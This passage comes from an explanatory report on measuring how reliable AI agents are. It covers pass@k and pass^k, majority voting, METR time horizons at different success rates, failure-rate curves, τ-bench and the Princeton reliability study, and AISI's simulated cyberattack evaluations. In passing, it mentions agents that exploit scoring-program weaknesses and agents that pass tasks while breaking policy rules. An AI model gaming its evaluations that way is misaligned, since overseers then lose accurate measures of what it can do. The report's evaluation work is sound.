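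*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much shared errors can reduce the benefit of voting. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the panel may explain part of that shortfall, but 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote if their errors were independent.

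Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Numbers and multiple-choice options are easy to compare. For mathematical expressions, *LLMs as a Jury* counts two answers as equal if they are symbolically equivalent. Nine fixes for a software bug may all use different code even if six of them work, which leaves no most common answer. Research reports have the same problem unless people first reduce each one to a conclusion that can be matched with the others.

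### When pass@k describes a real ability

Several attempts help only if something can pick out a good one, and pass@k assumes that it can. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the result of choosing the best of *k* samples using an oracle that knows the tests in advance. In their evaluation, a version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, and the tests to identify a working program, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the attempt in which the model had assigned the highest average probability to its own text, which needs no tests, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from 100 attempts depended on the tests.

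The Colombian law questions had a similar gap. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of them, but a lawyer with 15 conflicting answers would still have to find out which was right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) treats getting a right answer among the samples and recognising it as separate obstacles. A method that overrules the majority vote can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

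Extra attempts may help very little when there is no good way to check the answers. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling multiple answers gave no consistent gain in accuracy on five benchmarks without convenient checks, even with 25 times the computation of a single answer.

A pass@8 of 99.9% measures an AI together with its checker. A milestone that counts this figure has to specify who or what does the checking. Without a checker, a user who picks one of the eight attempts at random succeeds 60% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

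### Which standard shows that a capability exists

Harding and Sharadin note in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that researchers test for capabilities without having examined what it means for a model to have one. Part of the disagreement is about the success rate required on a single attempt, which depends on how repeated attempts are scored. Suppose "can do the task" means a 95% chance of meeting the chosen standard. If one success in eight attempts is enough, the AI needs a success rate of about 31% on a single attempt. If a majority of nine yes/no answers must be right, it needs 75%. If all eight attempts must succeed, it needs 99.4%.

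The case for counting a single success is that it proves the AI can do the task, and one success is enough when the task is proving a theorem or attacking a power grid. An attacker whose AI has a 0.1% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and about a 95% chance in 3,000. This assumes that failed attempts are cheap and don't alert the victim.

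A single success can be a lucky guess. Random guessing has a pass@8 of 99.6% on yes/no questions and 90% on questions with four options. If the success rate is above zero, pass@k approaches 100% as *k* grows, so with unlimited attempts a program that types random letters can write any proof. A checked proof shows that the theorem is true even if the program found it by luck, but it doesn't show that the program can prove another theorem.

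A limit on *k* solves much of this, because it turns "at least once" into a minimum success rate. With 100 attempts, a 95% chance of at least one success requires a success rate of about 3%, and with 1,000 attempts about 0.3%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum directly by counting a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of success exceeds a chosen threshold, which excludes "lucky guesses". It treats tasks with a probability close to zero as out of reach. A single success is least informative for the tasks in between.

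Consistency matters most when nobody checks the work. Yao and colleagues recommend pass@k for finding solutions when good tests exist and pass^k for agents that deal with customers, and Anthropic gives developers similar advice. Some definitions of capability include consistency. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability only if its average performance stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes in the wording of the task. pass^k alone does not test the effect of rewording, because it repeats the same task. An agent could pass all eight attempts at "cancel my order" but fail when a customer writes "I no longer want this".

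Requiring consistency can also be too strict. As *k* grows, pass^k falls towards zero for anyone who ever makes a mistake. A skilled engineer who repairs a bug nine times out of ten has a pass^8 of 43%, but few people would conclude that the engineer can't repair bugs. An agent with a 99% success rate has a pass^100 of only 37%. The choice of *k* is as arbitrary here as it is for pass@k. A single failure is also weak evidence, since *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that it may result from ambiguous wording or from a grading program that misread the answer.

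Majority voting is a standard between requiring one success and requiring success on every attempt. It ignores both occasional mistakes and lucky successes, and it needs no outside checker, so it is a fair test of what a model usually concludes. Its weakness, both as a standard and as a method, is that a misconception repeated in nine runs looks like firm knowledge. It also gives no credit when a model finds the right answer in only one run out of ten, even though that kind of success matters for a proof.

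Such rare successes may be an early sign to forecasters that an AI will become more reliable. According to Milletarì and Kundu, a gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that a model can produce but doesn't produce consistently, and developers can make these solutions more likely with further training. An AI that succeeds in 5% of attempts today might therefore reach 60% sooner than one that has never succeeded. But they add that pass@k neither predicts nor limits how well the model will perform after such training.

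## How success rates fall as tasks get longer

A milestone may require a 99% success rate, but METR's best-known figures for AI progress are time horizons at a 50% success rate. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, at which an AI's success rate falls to a stated level. An AI with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours. To work out its 80% or 99% horizon from that figure, a forecaster has to assume a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer.

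### A constant chance of failure

The simplest such curve comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). Ord assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, however far it has got. The minutes are human working time, so a task that takes a person an hour counts as 60 minutes even if the agent finishes it in five.

Suppose the agent gets through each minute with probability *s*. It completes a task of *t* minutes only if it gets through all of them, so its success rate is *p* = *s*ᵗ. This is the formula for pass^k with minutes in place of attempts. At the 50% horizon *h*, *s*ʰ = 1/2, which gives

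*p* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Taking logarithms and solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* · ln(1/*p*) / ln 2

For *p* = 0.8, ln(1.25) is 0.223 and ln 2 is 0.693, so the 80% horizon is 0.223/0.693, or 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times, or about 1/70. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

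The 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks succeeds on 64% of two-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

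### METR's logistic curve

METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length. This curve is easiest to understand through the odds of failure, (1 − *p*)/*p*, which are 1 at a 50% success rate and 1/4 at 80%. It assumes that the odds of failure grow by the same factor every time the task length doubles:

(1 − *p*)/*p* = (*t*/*h*)^β

The slope β determines how steeply success falls. Solving for *t* gives the conversion in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

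*t* = *h* · ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore (1/4)^(1/β) times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is (1/99)^(1/β) times it. These ratios can differ from one AI to another because the logistic curve has a second adjustable number, β, whereas Ord's model gives every AI the same ratios.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length. The conversion formula uses the slope per unit of the natural logarithm of task length, which is 0.6/ln 2, or 0.87. At that slope, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which agrees with the ratio METR measured in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon.

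### Claude Opus 4.5 at 99%

On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. From the 50% horizon alone, the constant-failure model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured value.

A logistic curve can pass through both points, 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. This requires (1/4)^(1/β) to equal 27/289, or 0.093, so 1/β is 1.71. At 99% success, the curve gives a task length of 289 × (1/99)^1.71 minutes, or about 7 seconds.

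| Success rate | Constant-failure model | Logistic through both measured points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The two predictions at 99% differ by a factor of 37. That is more than the uncertainty in the 50% horizon itself, since METR's 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes spans a factor of 11. To meet a milestone of 99% success on one-hour tasks, an AI system would need a 50% horizon of 69 hours under the constant-failure model, or about 2,600 hours (15 months of full-time work) under this logistic curve.

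METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon directly. According to METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), that would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The original set had 170 tasks in total. Any 99% horizon for Opus 4.5 is therefore an extrapolation that depends largely on the assumed curve.

The 80% horizon is closer to the data, but it also depends on the curve. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reproduces a statement in which METR attributed the wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons to the model's relative strength on longer tasks. A commenter on the post noted that the model succeeded on about a quarter of tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours. A curve that falls steadily with length cannot fit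 that pattern.

Failures on very easy tasks can also distort a logistic curve, because it predicts almost certain success on them. To show this, METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success in the results of the later Claude Opus 4.6. The curve became steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

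### How well the constant-failure model fits

Ord tested his constant-failure model against METR's early data by drawing its curves over METR's charts for six agents. His model fitted some agents better than the logistic curve did and others worse. He judged the two fits about equal and preferred his model because it was simpler. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI in that data, METR had measured time horizons of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. From the 50% figure, Ord's model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which was within the margin of error.

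He claimed only that the rate was roughly constant, and called for a formal statistical comparison. He also warned that the result might not extend beyond METR's tasks, which could be scored by a program, involved no other agents and placed few limits on resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also fit the constant-rate model somewhat better than average. The model predicts an 80% horizon a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR's average was a fifth.

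People's results did not fit a constant failure rate. They succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half and on more than 20% of those that took twelve hours. A constant rate would give 0.4% at twelve hours, which is eight half-lives. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph mixed people of different ability.

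Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, made a more formal test with the Weibull curve, a standard way to describe how long things last before they fail:

*p* = (1/2)^((*t*/*h*)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's model, in which the failure rate is constant. If κ is below 1, the failure rate appears to decline as the task goes on. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With κ = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon.

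The evidence against a constant failure rate did not show which curve to use instead. Hamilton's Weibull curve fitted better than the logistic for seven AIs and worse for seven others. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic estimate, and calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR compared about a dozen curves by how well each predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI did best, and the Weibull curve was among several that came close.

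### Why the model can fail

The constant-failure model treats a task as a chain of steps in which one failure ruins the whole attempt. Agents can often notice and repair their errors. For instance, a coding agent may see a test fail and fix the bug it introduced. The failure rate can still be constant when agents repair errors. If an agent catches nine in ten of its mistakes throughout a task, the rate of ruinous mistakes falls to a tenth and the half-life becomes ten times as long, but the curve keeps its shape. The shape changes if the risk of failure depends on how far the agent has got. Hamilton suggests, for example, that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later.

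Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. The agent's failure rate is constant throughout each task. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes. The ratio is about a fifth, as in METR's data, while the constant-failure model predicts a third. The longest tasks that the agent completes are almost all easy ones, which makes its failure rate seem to decline with length.

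Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that it applies to any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Exactly the same curve can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or from a mixture in which the failure rate rises during each task. Hamilton's result therefore rules out one constant rate shared by all tasks, but it does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

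Zhao used METR's repeated runs to distinguish between the explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two successes in a row on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate falls during a task, two successes should be as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long. For Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, two successes were about as likely as one success on a task only 1.4 times as long. This multiple was below 2 for all five leading AIs in that data, which suggests that failure rates rise during tasks, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion.

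This evidence is weaker than it looks. When Zhao used only the tasks in METR's newer set that people had completed under timed conditions, no leading AI still showed a statistically clear difference from a constant rate. Even a clear difference might only mean that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an AI. Zhao concludes that researchers would have to test agents on several lengths of the same task.

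Researchers also disagree about how much the spread in difficulty affects the 80% horizon. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) modelled the spread explicitly and estimated that, on a random task of a given length, 80% horizons are about ten times shorter than METR reports. His estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. A statistician who works with METR replied that METR's curve already reflects the spread because METR fits it to all tasks of each length. The statistician added that a similar model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

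The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AIs. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard 228 METR tasks were for 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Under the constant-failure model, by contrast, an AI with a half-life of 10 minutes would succeed on 87% of 2-minute tasks and 12.5% of 30-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's own curve, which can flatten in this range, predicted results on unseen tasks better than a logistic curve did.

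Finally, some tasks may be impossible for a given AI, perhaps because it cannot read a certain kind of file. Suppose this is true of 2% of tasks at every length and the constant-failure model holds for the rest. The 80% horizon is then 0.30 of the 50% horizon instead of 0.32, too small a difference to detect in METR's data. But the AI has no 99% horizon, because it fails on at least 2% of even the shortest tasks.

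An AI often gets the same result every time it attempts a given task. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one AI on one task were all successes or all failures. If success depended only on task length and luck, about 60% would have been. The agents' failures are therefore much less random than the constant-failure model assumes when it gives every task of the same length the same chance of success. The 83% includes tasks that an AI always solved, so it does not show how many tasks were impossible.

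## Experiments that run the same task many times

METR's repeated runs came from an effort to measure task length. Other researchers repeat tasks specifically to find out how consistent agents are.

### Customer service: τ-bench and its successors

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues released in 2024, simulates customer service. One language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline and follows hidden instructions about what to ask for. The agent talks to this customer, looks up records and changes a database, within the limits of a written company policy. At the end, a program checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent gave the customer the required information, such as the amount of a refund. The shop has 115 tasks and the airline 50. The customer's wording varies between runs, so repeated runs show whether an agent can handle the same request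 in different conversations.

GPT-4o, the best model in the test, averaged 61.2% on the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was just below 25%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. An agent that solved a little under a quarter of the tasks every time, and had a 50% chance on each of the others, would get almost the same two scores as GPT-4o.

Yao and colleagues also studied 36 failed conversations. In just over half, the agent entered a wrong detail in the database or gave the customer wrong information. In a quarter it misapplied the policy, and in most of the rest it handled only part of the request. The scores are slightly too high, since an agent can pass while breaking a rule, for instance by issuing a return before the customer has confirmed it.

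*τ²-Bench* (2025) added telecom tasks in which customers have to carry out some steps themselves. Agents did much worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything alone. Models have since improved, and according to Sierra, the company that maintains these benchmarks, the leading ones now routinely solve more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first try.

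*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a harder set of tasks at a simulated bank, where the agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes this as typical of real workplaces, because companies hold internal knowledge that no model saw in training. GPT-5.2 solved 25.5% of the tasks on the first try, and its pass^4 was 9.3%. If attempts were independent and every task had the same chance of success, pass^4 would have been 0.4%, so again the agent was dependable on a small group of tasks. When Sierra gave the agents the right documents, the best first-try score was still only about 40%. By May, the best score without this help had reached 37.4% (Barres, 2026).

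Higher accuracy doesn't always bring consistency or speed. Sierra found that some lower-scoring models were much more consistent over repeated trials, and that some models took nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy. Speed matters most on the phone, where an agent has to reply at once. Sierra's *τ-Voice* found that voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clear audio, compared with 85% for GPT-5 in writing. It reported that the best voice agent had reached 67% by April 2026. These scores come from single attempts, so they don't show how reliably a voice agent would complete the same task over repeated trials.

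### The Princeton reliability study

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way |
| | Actions, by type | Whether the agent uses the same kinds of action each time |
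| | Actions, by order | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost and time stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much remains when data formats or tool names change |
| | Prompt | How much remains when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with 80% stated confidence succeed 80% of the time |
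| | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident when it is right |
| | Brier score | Both of these together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | How serious the violations are |

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The latest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and asked the agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. An AI judge checked for violations, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid.

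The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose more slowly than accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and newer models broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency remained low for all models. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more from run to run.

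The size of this lag depends partly on how the group built the score. Most models were already close to the maximum on faults and environment, two of the three parts of robustness, so a large part of the overall score had little room to rise. The separate metrics are therefore more informative than the total. With only five runs, an agent can also look consistent by luck on the outcome consistency measure. On tasks with a 50% chance of success, the true consistency is 0, but five runs often split four to one or five to none, and the average score is 0.2. For an agent with accuracy *a* and the same chance of success on every task, the expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × (2*a* − 1)². The table compares this expected score with the results of four of the 13 agents in Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an online table of results.

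| Accuracy | Measured outcome consistency | Expected with equal chances on every task |
|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 78.5% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 65.4% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 32.1% | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The two agents in the middle were close to the expected score, so their failures were spread almost at random over the tasks, and one run did little to predict which tasks they would fail in the next. The most accurate agent was more consistent from run to run. The least accurate one scored well mainly because it kept failing the same tasks.

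Errors in the benchmark also affected the scores. Cuadron and colleagues had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and the Princeton group removed those tasks. Some answer keys were wrong, and others required an action that the airline's policy forbade, such as cancelling a flight that the customer had no right to cancel. The highest accuracy of any agent was 58.8% on all 50 tasks, according to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 83.1% on the remaining 26. Predictability also improved on the smaller set, because the faulty keys had made confident, correct agents look overconfident. Consistency did not improve reliably, so the faulty tasks do not explain the low consistency scores. The faulty tasks do affect the older τ-bench airline results, which come from all 50 tasks.

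The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each. Where possible, the researchers set the models' "temperature" to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness in their output, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory: whether they can recover from a failure, and whether people can govern them. It also warns that rankings of agents change with the choice of tasks and judge.

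### When one success counts

Researchers who look for dangerous or scientifically valuable abilities often treat a single success as enough to show the ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on attacks of this kind. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

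Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An earlier model with a 5% success rate would have had a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, so the first model to finish the task may not be the first one capable of it.

In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI reports that GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. A lead this large over the older Mythos would still appear nearly one time in five if the newer version were no better. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

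A 30% success rate is serious if the attacker can try again, but retrying may be harder outside the test. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the test networks had no active defenders or security monitoring.

The case for counting a single success is stronger in mathematics, because a failed attempt at a proof wastes only time and money. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of the unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In the official test by the research organisation Epoch AI, each AI gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none.

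Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and various software setups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five problems at least once across all attempts.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
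| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The two problems that Astra solved in the official test are the ones it solved every time. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300, so the official test would have stopped those attempts before they succeeded. The increase from two solved problems to five is therefore due at least as much to the larger budgets as to the repetition. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the official test.

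Astra failed all 172 of its attempts at the remaining problems. It tried most of them between two and five times, too few to rule out a small chance of success. An AI with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail three times in a row 73% of the time.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI lists these solutions separately and does not count them towards any model's score. Calculating a success rate requires the number of failures as well as the published proofs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* made this point about ten mathematical results from OpenAI. Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but it had not disclosed how many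 or what the failures cost.

Two runs can also have the same score but solve different problems. On the 48 very hard maths problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the older model GPT-5 Pro solved six in each of two runs, one in its web app and one in Epoch AI's own software. Together the runs solved eight different problems, so the model solved only four both times. It scored 13% in each run, but would have scored 17% if one success per problem were enough and 8% if both runs had to succeed.

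### A million steps without an error

Voting can turn an unreliable model into a very reliable system when the task suits it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most extreme demonstration, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier research, leading models nearly always failed beyond five or six disks when one model had to write out the whole solution.

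The system, called MAKER, splits the puzzle into single moves. Each request to the model contains the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model, OpenAI's small and cheap GPT-4.1 mini, returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the request until one answer has three more votes than any other, then uses the winning position as the starting point for the next move.

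If each vote is independently right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Without voting, a system that gets 1 move in 1,000 wrong would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. With voting and a margin of *k* = 3, it would get about one move in a billion wrong and have a 99.9% chance of solving the puzzle without a mistake. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need just a few more votes per step.

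MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, but this was a single full run, so the evidence for its reliability comes partly from the formula. Meyerson and colleagues had chosen the margin to give at least a 95% chance of success, based on error rates from a sample of moves.

The main threat was that separate runs would make the same mistake. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs never made a mistake on the same move. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would explain, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced the problem by discarding answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since both were signs of faulty reasoning.

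This method suits tasks that people can divide into small steps in advance. Voting also has to work on every step, so it must be possible to compare the answers, and the right one must be the most common. The Towers of Hanoi meets these conditions, and the researchers supplied the strategy. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve it, but they wanted to test whether a model could carry out clear instructions over a very long task.

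Much office work does not divide up so neatly. Fixing a software bug, for example, starts with finding out what the steps are. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which is carrying out known steps, from the insight needed to find them, and they leave insight to future work. In a preliminary experiment, a second version of the system that had to find the steps itself gave promising results on multiplying large numbers.

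## Time horizons measured at different success rates

METR publishes two time horizons for the AIs it tests, one at a 50% success rate and one at 80%. Comparing them shows how much an AI's time horizon shrinks when the required success rate rises. METR's data covers models from 2019 onwards, so it also shows whether the 80% horizon has grown as fast as the 50% horizon.

### How METR calculates a horizon

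METR starts with a fixed suite of tasks, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled person a few seconds and the longest more than a working day. Each task has complete instructions and a program that scores the result, so nobody has to judge the answers.

METR then measures how long the tasks take people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's first paper, the professionals earned extra for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

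METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, the square root of one times four, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half hours. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would make its task lengths about 25% longer overall. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or the times of people who tried the task during quality checks.

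METR next connects the model to software that lets it use tools, adjusts this software on a small set of practice tasks, and starts six independent runs of every task in the main set. Each run has limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a weakness in the scoring program instead of doing the work.

Each pass or failure has a human working time for the task. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve to these results and finds the task lengths at which the predicted success rate is 50% and 80%. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random samples of its tasks and runs, fitting a new curve to each sample. The confidence interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

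Until March 2026, the fit also included a term that METR later recognised as a mistake. Removing it shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so older published values are not exactly comparable with newer ones.

### What a horizon doesn't measure

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long an AI can work alone. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task, because 1,000 people could share the work. A typical long task is debugging a complex program in which each fix reveals new problems, so the worker has to remember what has already failed.

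A horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the suite. METR used the same method in other fields and found that horizons for maths were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even for software, METR compares models with a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone who works on it every day might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

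An AI's chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon can be well above or below 50%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### 50% and 80% horizons for the same models

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, and the second, introduced in January 2026, has 228. The table marks which suite each result comes from, because changing the tasks changes the horizons. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses METR's chart to argue that such figures greatly overstate what AI achieves in real work inside AI companies.

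| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| o3 | Original | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | Original | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Second | About 12 hours | Just over 1 hour | About 10% |
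| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Second | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours | At most 25% |

On the original suite, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon fell from a quarter to less than a tenth within nine months. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. A forecaster whose milestone required 80% success would have seen almost no progress between those two models.

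Some of this fall may come from the method, because METR's curve has only two parameters. If an AI gets better at long tasks, the best-fitting curve may become flatter, and a flatter curve can cross 80% at a shorter length. METR acknowledges that better results on tasks near an AI's 20% horizon can lower its 80% horizon, and that the 80% figure was "kind of an afterthought". A more flexible curve would help, but the suite has too few tasks to fit one with more than a couple of extra parameters.

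The ratio for Mythos Preview is an upper bound because only a lower bound is known for its 50% horizon. If the true 50% horizon were 40 hours, the ratio would be 10%, about the same as for Opus 4.6.

### Growth at the two success rates

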